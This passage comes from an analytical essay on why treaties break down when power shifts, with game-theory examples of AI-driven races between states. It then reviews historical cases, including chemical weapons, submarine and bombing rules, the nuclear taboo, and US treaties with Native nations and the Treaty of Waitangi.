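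Consider a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. B would win a war with probability p now and p′ in the next period. The winner takes the pie in every period that remains, and war costs each side c per period. Fighting now is therefore worth 2(p − c) to B. If B waits, the most A can give it in this period is the whole pie, worth 1. In the next period A will offer only what B could get by fighting at that point, which is p′ − c. So war comes if

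2(p − c) > 1 + p′ − c.

Suppose p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, so that fighting now is worth 1.6 to B. If B's chance of winning will drop to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.1 to B, so B attacks. If it will drop only to 0.8, peace can be worth up to 1.7, so A can offer B enough to prevent an attack.

The war at p′ = 0.2 is wasteful for both. If A could commit to giving B 0.85 of the pie in each period, B would get 1.7 and A would get 0.3, while a war gives A nothing on average. But A needs to offer only 0.1 in the second period, and B knows it. Being the better negotiator would not help B much. Even if B could set the terms in the second period, the most it could demand without A preferring war is 0.3, which makes peace worth 1.3 to B.

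Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Some German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, though Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) identifies a general condition behind this and several related cases. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains to be divided after each side gets what it could win by fighting. There is always some surplus because war destroys things. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the surplus, and the larger the shift in power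 the two sides can get through peacefully.

The same condition covers a sudden advantage from striking first, which matters because a cyberattack or a drone swarm might disable an opponent before it can respond. Suppose each side would win 60 per cent of the wars it started and 40 per cent of the wars the other started, and that war destroys a tenth of the pie. Each side can expect 54 per cent of the original pie by attacking now, and no division gives both of them that much. If war would destroy three tenths, each side needs only 42 per cent, so peace is possible. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power.

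A state may also attack to avoid the cost of staying armed. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. An agreement that requires both sides to spend heavily to guard against AI-enabled attack could become harder to keep for the same reason, even if the balance of power between them doesn't change.

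### When one move ends the game

As Keohane noted, a sudden attack can end the game, and repetition then gives A no reason for restraint. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

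If state A has a decisive strategic advantage over state B, A gets whatever it takes from B, and nothing B does can affect A's payoff in later years. By definition, outsiders cannot restrain A either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance at more than half that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a repeated game that ends when someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In each round, two countries choose between developing AGI carefully and racing. If one races, the other can respond by racing in every later round until the game ends.

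A country can gain by starting a race if AGI is likely to arrive soon, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose two careful countries earn 3 each per round, two racers earn 1 each, and a lone racer earns 5. AGI is worth 10 to the country that gets it first and 2 to the other, but both lose 1 if either was racing. A lone racer gets there first 70 per cent of the time. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, staying careful is worth 33.0 to a country and starting a race is worth 17.8. At a 70 per cent chance per round, staying careful is worth 7.3 and starting a race is worth 7.7. The prize is the same in both cases, but when AGI is likely to arrive that soon, too few rounds remain for the threat of retaliation to deter racing.

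Cooperation would be harder to sustain if everyone knew when the last round would be. Neither A nor B would have a reason to keep the agreement in that round, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about the date prevents this and is one reason an agreement might last until quite near the end.

A could try to reassure B by making costly promises in advance, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two difficulties with this. The first, the power shift problem, is that A's good behaviour today shows only how it acts while other states can constrain it. An aggressive A would behave well for a few years if it expected to win everything afterwards, and a penalty that looks enormous now may look trivial once A's economy has grown many times over. The second, the type shift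 problem, is that A's government may change, or the same people may want different things once they could dominate everyone.

### Would the shift be that large?

The case against B's treaty is strong if A gains a large, sudden and permanent lead, but there are several reasons to doubt that A would.

One option is for the two states to grow together. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that powers could preserve the repeated game by keeping their relative strength stable and retaliating against small breaches. Both would have to be patient, each would have to see what the other was capable of, and neither could be allowed to reach a position where a single breach would be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought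 thinks such a balance may be too fragile, mainly because a state might be able to build the decisive technology in secret.

A shift in power is also less dangerous if it is slow. Suppose A and B are equally strong and there are five periods left, with the pie and the cost of war as before. If B's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 after the first period, fighting now is worth 2.0 to B and peace at most 1.0, so B fights. If it instead drops by 0.1 each period, to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, A can keep the peace by giving B 0.8 of the pie in the first period, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and nothing.

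B never fights but still ends up with nothing. A slow shift in power can therefore keep the peace even as B loses what the treaty gave it, and someone who counted only wars would wrongly conclude that the treaty still worked.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that large and rapid shifts in economic power have been exceedingly rare. That is reassuring about ordinary growth but weak evidence about transformative AI. Whether a shift counts as slow also depends on how quickly states can renegotiate. A five-year shift is gradual if states can revise their terms every year, but sudden if they need five years to negotiate a treaty.

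Fearon doubts that AI will give a state a decisive advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the state with better AI could not be confident of destroying all of its rival's weapons at once, because it could never rehearse the attack in realistic conditions and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the rival from smuggling a bomb into one of the attacker's cities. North Korea has far fewer people and far less wealth than the United States, but its nuclear forces still make an invasion very dangerous.

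If Fearon is right, B can still hurt A badly after a breach, which keeps P low and the game going. But this helps only states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable protector. It also protects B's survival better than it protects a border province, since B might not risk nuclear war over a province, and A might guess this. Leaders also act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified.

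Finally, neither side may know who will come out ahead. Forethought gives an example in which two powers have even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1 unit. If each values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000, so both would want to sign an agreement to share. But as with Tomasik's two movements, the winner has no reason to keep the agreement once the uncertainty is gone.

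However, uncertainty makes B less likely to attack. Patell and Guest argue that A needs to reassure B much less if B doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it. In the two-period example, suppose A has promised B 0.8 of the pie in the second period, and B's chance of winning a war will certainly fall from 0.9 to 0.2. B will stay at peace only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that A will keep its word. If B's strength is instead equally likely to fall or stay the same, B needs to be only 43 per cent sure.

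### What the calculations leave out

The models above treat each state as a single actor that does whatever benefits it most, but real governments are divided. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help the faction stay in office. Conversely, a government that would gain from breaking a treaty might hold back because its own army or voters would object.

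The calculations give the point where a purely self-interested A would want to cheat. But officials also act from habit, so the actual breach could come months or decades later, the kind of lag Krasner described.

Another gap is how attacking would solve B's problem. The two-period example simply assumes that the winner keeps the pie and bargaining ends. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticises the standard account for not explaining how fighting removes the commitment problem. If A could lose a war and still build transformative AI a few years later, B would have gained very little by attacking.

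Fearon's model also assumes that no third party can guarantee a bargain, but in practice A's trading partners and allies might punish it for cheating. When A gets 9 from cheating and 4 a year afterwards, no amount of patience could save the agreement. If sanctions cut that 4 to 2, enough patience could save it, with a threshold of 0.86. Sanctions, like reputation in Keohane's account, work only while A still needs the states imposing them.

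A's leaders might also think it wrong to break their word. In the same case, without sanctions, keeping the treaty brings A 3 a year. If keeping their word is worth another 2 a year to A's leaders, the total is 5 and the threshold is 0.8. If it is worth 1 or less, no amount of patience is enough. For patience to be enough, they must value keeping their word at more than the extra amount A would get in an ordinary year after betraying B, compared with an ordinary year at peace, but they need not value it as highly as everything they could take from B.

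## Did rules of war survive the arrival of new weapons?

Nobody can know in advance how much A's leaders would give up to keep their word. The closest evidence comes from past wars in which a new weapon made it more tempting to break an existing rule. Historians have closely studied four such weapons: poison gas, submarines, bombers and nuclear weapons.

### Poison gas

The 1899 declaration against gas projectiles formally remained in place during the First World War but had almost no effect on how anyone fought. States had promised at a peace conference in The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. This was a weak defence, since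 another Hague rule banned poison altogether, and both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. By 1918 gas had killed or injured more than a million people.

States tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It was broader than the old promise but looked weak. Parties could still make and store gas, many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Protocol when the Second World War began. The weapon had also become far deadlier. A German chemist discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war, while the Allies had nothing comparable. Yet the armies in Europe fought for nearly six years and almost never used gas in battle. Germany did, however, use gas to murder civilians on an enormous scale in its extermination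 camps.

The usual explanation for the restraint on the battlefield is fear of retaliation. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites the German general Ochsner's account that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because the Allies might use gas on Germany.

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, think fear of retaliation leaves too much unexplained. They list wars in which nobody used gas even though one side did not have to fear retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French war in Algeria. American forces also did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective.

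Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation would have prevented the use of gas in particular. Britain and Germany could also retaliate for fire-bombing and attacks on merchant ships, but this didn't prevent either. They answer that diplomats had treated gas as a separate kind of weapon for decades, so everyone understood that using it first would be a momentous step. Legal and moral opposition had also kept armies from adopting gas as standard equipment, which left them poorly prepared to use it in 1939. Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, adds in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that the public got used to pictures of bombed civilians but never to pictures of gassed ones.

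The exceptions don't fit this account well. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 despite having ratified the Protocol. Japan used gas in China, Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Most of the victims had no gas of their own. The Pacific example is also weaker than it looks, because Japan could have retaliated with gas against Chinese troops, and Germany might have taken American use as permission to use gas itself.

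British records suggest that the norm against gas would not have held on its own. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany and dismissed the moral objection as a matter of changing fashion. The chiefs advised against it, largely because Germany would retaliate. The taboo may have kept leaders from discussing gas more often, but when they did discuss it, deterrence seems to have been the deciding factor.

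A norm can also survive being violated. After the first large-scale chemical attack in 25 years, in Syria in 2013, *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the outcry had reinforced the norm against chemical weapons, and noted that both sides denied using gas. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans possession as well as use. But international inspectors later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, so the norm affected what the government said more reliably than what it did.

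### Submarines and bombers

By long custom, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop it, search it, and get everyone on board to safety before sinking it. A submarine could hardly do this, because it had no room for passengers and few men to spare for a boarding party, and an armed merchant ship could sink it once it surfaced. In the First World War, Germany began sinking ships without warning in 1915, cut back after American protests, and began unrestricted attacks in February 1917. The United States entered the war two months later.

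The great powers then restored the old rule almost unchanged. The London Protocol of 1936 gave submarines the same duties as surface warships, with exceptions only for ships that resisted or persistently refused to stop. Nearly fifty states had accepted it by 1939, including Germany. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. The captain had broken his orders, and Berlin denied responsibility. But over the following months Hitler removed the restrictions one by one, and in August 1940 Germany declared a total blockade of Britain.

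The United States had championed the submarine rules for years, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, its navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the Protocol, but they did not base his sentence on it because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships on sight. The Protocol has no expiry date and is still in force, but like the Kellogg–Briand Pact, it has survived in form with almost no effect.

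The rules on bombing were weaker from the start. In 1899 states banned the dropping of explosives from balloons, but only for five years, and France and Germany stayed out when others renewed the ban in 1907. A commission of lawyers drafted a fuller code in 1923 that would have forbidden bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted it. That left an exchange of promises in 1939, when President Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

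German aircraft bombed Polish towns from the first days of the war. Restraint between Britain and Germany lasted about eight months. In May 1940, after Germany had attacked in the west and bombed Rotterdam, the British cabinet allowed raids on industry in the Ruhr. In August German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin in reply. Germany began its sustained bombing of London in September, and by 1943 the Allies were burning large parts of cities.

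The draft code did influence later law. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks meant to terrorise civilians and forbids attackers from treating separate military targets across a city as a single target. These rules came more than thirty years after the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo.

### What the armed forces wanted

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares the rules on gas, submarines and bombers. The comparison is unusually good because the same governments fought the same war under all three sets of rules. The submarine rules collapsed within a year, even though they were precise and most states had accepted them, which suggests that the quality of a rule did not determine whether it survived.

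Legro concluded that the organisational culture of each country's armed forces, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight a war, explains the pattern best. Whether an international rule held depended on whether it agreed with these beliefs. The Royal Air Force had believed since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, and had planned for it. The German navy expected to fight Britain by attacking trade. British admirals expected battleships to decide the war at sea, and Britain kept to the submarine rules for longer than Germany did. Neither the British nor the German army saw gas as part of the way it wanted to fight.

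This finding implies that B could negotiate an excellent treaty and still be in danger if A's generals had spent ten years planning campaigns that the treaty forbids. It also suggests that B should watch what A's armed forces rehearse, which may be a better guide to A's conduct than what its foreign ministry says.

But military culture may itself reflect circumstances. Germany's navy favoured submarines partly because it could not match the British fleet and because Britain had to import much of its food. Britain's air force was the only service that could reach Germany after the fall of France. Officers with no such traditions could sensibly have made either choice. The American navy is harder for Legro to explain, because it had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships but still abandoned the rules on its first day at war. Culture probably explains when and how states break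 rules better than it explains whether a state facing a desperate war will keep a rule that hinders it.

### The Charter and the atomic bomb

Fifty states signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb twenty days later and destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, before the Charter came into force. Almost none of the Charter's negotiators knew about the bomb.

John Foster Dulles advised the American delegation at the San Francisco conference that drew up the UN Charter. In August 1953, as Secretary of State, he told the American Bar Association that it was a "pre-atomic age charter" and in that sense obsolete before it took effect. He was mainly talking about disarmament, although people sometimes quote the remark as a verdict on the whole document. He thought the delegates would have written much stronger provisions on arms if they had known about the atomic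 bomb.

The text of the UN Charter has survived almost intact. Members have amended it only to enlarge two of its councils and adjust the voting rules to match. It still contains the ban on force, the right of self-defence and the five permanent members' vetoes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The Charter's effect is harder to judge, because states have conquered less territory since 1945 but the Charter is only one possible reason.

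Nuclear weapons changed what the UN Charter's rules could accomplish. The Charter's drafters imagined the great powers jointly sending troops against an aggressor. The veto already prevented this when the aggressor was one of the Security Council's five permanent members, and nuclear weapons would have made it suicidal even without a veto. Nuclear weapons also strained the rule that a state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs, because a state that waits for a nuclear attack may have little left to defend.

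The Charter had no specific provisions on the bomb, so governments tried to build a new institution. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

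Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

The order of the steps created a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and could back out. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its lead in exchange for a promise of inspections. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk for each side, but it isn't clear that either wanted a deal enough to try them. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. President Truman told Baruch that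 the United States should not give up its bombs until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

Some of the plan reappeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis, and uses the agency as one example. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and the modern taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres. If Chesterman is right, new rules for a new weapon usually arrive after somebody has suffered from it, and that could well be B.

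### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No treaty banned atomic bombs in 1945, so their later non-use is a test of whether a norm against a weapon can develop after the weapon exists. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that such a norm did develop, and that it helps explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Tannenwald's evidence comes mostly from the United States, which had little nuclear retaliation to fear in its first decade as a nuclear power. In their joint work, Price and Tannenwald point to crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait islands and Dien Bien Phu, where the French were losing to Vietnamese forces. American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in several of these crises but never used them. In 1991 they effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, although a small one could have worked in the desert.

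The taboo developed gradually. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima, which caused less destruction than the fire raid on Tokyo a few months earlier. A stigma formed later, as hydrogen bombs made nuclear war look out of proportion to any purpose, and it came to cover even the smallest nuclear weapons. Leaders at first saw it as an obstacle. According to the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it already had some influence.

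Price and Tannenwald attribute the non-use of nuclear weapons partly to the norm, but also to a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military usefulness, worry about allied opinion, and luck. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, so its monopoly years are weaker evidence than they seem of how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would behave. Sceptics add that the United States never faced a war in which its vital interests depended on using the bomb. Price and Tannenwald reply that its leaders considered nuclear use over far smaller stakes in the 1950s, whereas people now assume that only the direst emergency could justify it. That is a real change, but it does not show what leaders would do in such an emergency.

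### What the surveys found

Several research teams have surveyed the public about such emergencies. In *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. They then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike expected to kill the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share was 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance was 70 per cent, and just over half when it was 45 per cent. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

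Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's choice in a scenario where Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran in a ground war that would probably kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent of respondents approved of the bomb whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. However, War on the Rocks reported that respondents preferred the bomb to the ground war only when it would kill 100,000 civilians, not 2 million.

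The latest version of the experiment found less support. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gave a similar story to 2,957 American adults in 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war. When the story gave no number, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When it gave 40,000, exactly half did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

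Support also depended on which options people were offered. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million strike, 27.6 per cent wanted to use the bomb. When the same people could also choose the smaller strike, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain", the total rose to 40 per cent. Adding a worse option alongside the forbidden one should not weaken a strict taboo.

Allison and colleagues found stronger evidence of a norm. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to judge strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. They randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of casualties, which let them separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects. Respondents still ranked cyber attacks highest, then conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear weapons last. Seventy-six per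 cent chose another weapon with a 65 per cent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance.

Part of the difference may arise because China and Russia have nuclear weapons, whereas Iran in the earlier story did not. Respondents who feared nuclear retaliation would have given the same answers as those who thought using nuclear weapons was wrong. The political scientist Joshua Schwartz reported in Lawfare that 37 to 54 per cent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and none of the targets in those stories had nuclear weapons either.

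Russia's war in Ukraine is closer to the situation of A and B than any of these stories, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 64 per cent of Russians opposed even a demonstration explosion, and 71 per cent opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon there despite serious setbacks, but the threat of a Western response may have restrained it more than public opinion did.

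The officials who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons pay attention to public opinion, though those with the right training might feel a taboo that the public lacks. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a state that had none. Together, the surveys suggest that many people dislike nuclear weapons but weigh that dislike against other considerations. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm has not reached the stage where nobody thinks to question it.

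### What separates the rules that held

The table splits gas into three cases, because the same weapon met different rules and different victims.

| Case | What restraint would have cost | Could the victim reply in kind? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | A possible way out of the trench deadlock | Not for five months | Rule broken |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Fairly little, since troops had masks and armies had other weapons | Yes | Restraint held |
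| Gas in Ethiopia and China | An easy advantage over poorly protected troops | No | Restraint failed |
| Submarines, 1939–45 | The best means of cutting an island's supplies | Only in part | Rule broken |
| City bombing, 1939–45 | For Britain after June 1940, almost the only way to strike Germany | Yes | Restraint failed |
| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | Less than survival in most crises so far | Sometimes | Restraint has held |

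Governments kept the rules that did little to hinder them in the war they were fighting. This explains which rules survived better than fear of retaliation alone, since Britain and Germany could both bomb cities and both did. Even so, Germany did not use its nerve agent tabun in early 1945, when its leaders faced total defeat and had little left to lose from retaliation, although by then they also had few aircraft left to deliver it.

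The ban on gas may also have held because it was clear. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple limit, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. The limit on bombing was more complicated. Crews were allowed to attack factories but not the houses around them, yet they flew at night with poor navigation, and each side mistook the other's errors for deliberate policy.

A's treaty with B has one of these advantages, because a border is a clear line and everyone will know if A's army crosses it. But B's position seems closer to Ethiopia's than to Britain's, since A could take a province with little loss and B cannot reply in kind.

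Six cases can support only a modest conclusion. If a yes-or-no factor is unrelated to whether rules hold, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. If historians propose ten such factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 15 per cent, or 69 per cent if they allow one mismatch. The evidence is weaker still because three of the cases come from the same war, and anyone who estimates how much a side stood to lose by restraint already knows what happened.

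The sample also favors well-known cases. Allison and colleagues mention that a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139. The ban failed, and few people today have heard of it. Quiet successes are just as easy to miss. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and the ban gets little attention because so little has happened since.

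The record of nuclear non-use is the longest, but it is less informative than its length suggests. If the chance of nuclear use in war were 1 per cent every year, the world would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without it. At 3 per cent a year, that chance would be about 8 per cent. The record therefore makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it does not show whether the taboo is strong, or weak and governments have seldom had much reason to break it.

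## What became of treaties when one side grew far stronger?

In most of the wars above, the two sides stayed roughly equal or one had been weaker from the start. But A and B signed their treaty as equals, and then one grew far stronger. The closest precedents come from the nineteenth century, when industrial and settler states outgrew peoples they had once had to bargain with.

### Treaties with Native nations

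The young United States had good reason to keep its promises to Native American nations. It had little money and no real standing army, and it feared they would side with a European power. Carlos, Feir and Redish write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that Native nations arguably had the stronger forces, and that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war fought for a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

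In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaty terms changed as the balance of power shifted. He digitised almost 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911, then used a statistical method to compare their wording and place each document on a scale from less to more harsh. Words like "peace" and "friendship" were typical of the milder documents, while "relinquish" and "reservation" were typical of the harsher ones.

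Spirling found that the terms of US treaties with American Indian tribes started to worsen for the tribes in the 1820s, when the United States was becoming much stronger. They changed little in 1871, which historians often treat as a turning point because Congress then ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, a summary of the work, Spirling (2014) concluded that institutional details make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

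The test does not support so broad a conclusion. The 1871 reform changed which Americans did the negotiating but gave the tribes no new way to resist. An outside guarantor might have mattered more. The scale also measures only what each new agreement demanded, not whether the United States kept the old ones.

The pressure on a treaty depended heavily on the land's value. When officials urged Native communities in Michigan to move west, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think these communities could resist because settlers wanted their land less. The Cherokee had productive farms in Georgia, where prospectors also found gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but six years later the army marched most of the Cherokee west under a treaty their government had never approved.

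The earlier models treated A as a single actor, which left out a problem that California illustrates. In 1851 federal negotiators signed 18 treaties that left more than 100 Native nations with about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them. One of California's senators said that the whole army could not keep miners off the reservations once mining there became profitable. This was a convenient excuse, but a government may indeed find it harder to restrain its own citizens than to sign a treaty.

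### The Black Hills

The Treaty of Fort Laramie followed a war that the United States lost. In December 1866, Lakota Sioux fighters and their allies wiped out a force of about 80 soldiers near the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields. Teaching American History's *Fort Laramie Treaty* describes how this and similar defeats forced the United States to seek peace, close the road and abandon its forts. The two sides were evenly matched only in that region. The United States had nearly 40 million people and the Sioux tens of thousands at most, but the US government did not want to pay for a longer war.

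The treaty text in the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)* reserved what is now the western half of South Dakota for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, which are sacred to them. The Sioux also had a very strong safeguard on paper, since no later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three quarters of their adult men signed it.

The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes how the treaty failed. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. The army at first tried to keep miners out, though General Philip Sheridan said he would welcome settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights. In 1875 a government commission offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Grant decided the army would stop resisting the miners.

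Grant kept the decision confidential. A government that felt free to ignore the treaty would have had less reason to hide what it was doing, so the treaty probably still somewhat influenced what officials were willing to admit.

Officials then ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January 1876, although they had a treaty right to be where they were. Winter made this impossible, and the army attacked them as "hostiles". The Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June, but the army soon forced most of them to surrender. In August, Congress cut off food rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners got signatures from 10 per cent of the adult men, and Congress enacted the transfer in February 1877.

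Krasner's idea that custom delays change gets little support here. Generals William Sherman and Alfred Terry both signed the treaty in 1868. In 1876 Sherman commanded the army and Terry led the campaign against the Sioux, so the retirement of its makers can't explain why the treaty failed. The United States was not much stronger in 1875 than in 1868, but the gold had made the land more valuable, which raised the temptation to cheat. By the same logic, B has to worry about what AI makes valuable as well as how strong it makes A.

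Some of the treaty's legal force survived. When Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. But in 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with those treaties. The Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special act in 1920. They lost in 1942 and again in 1975, when the judges nevertheless doubted that American history contained "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress then allowed a new hearing.

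In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5 per cent simple interest a year, for a total of just over $100 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have made it about $2.6 billion. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Smithsonian magazine (2018) put the unclaimed award at $1.3 billion, and Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, later put it at more than $2 billion. The Court had enforced the Constitution's rule that the government must pay for property it takes, so it awarded the Sioux money for land they had not agreed to sell.

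Other treaties of the period have regained more of their effect. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the salmon catch in their traditional waters. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026) describes a land exchange that would let a company expand its storage of phosphate waste. Courts blocked the exchange because of the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes' treaty rights. Congress can still override the treaty, and the tribes are now opposing an attempt to revive the exchange through a military budget bill.

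### Waitangi

New Zealand's founding treaty, the Treaty of Waitangi, lost most of its effect and later recovered some of it. British officials and Māori chiefs signed it in February 1840, when there were about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 European settlers. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, while the Māori text gave it a vaguer right to govern and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. The settler population then doubled about every four years, and by 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori.

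The New Zealand government fought several Māori tribes in the 1860s and confiscated large areas of land. In 1865 it created the Native Land Court. NZHistory's *Events In History* describes the court as a way of turning communal land into individual titles, which settlers could buy more easily. Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 9 per cent in 1939.

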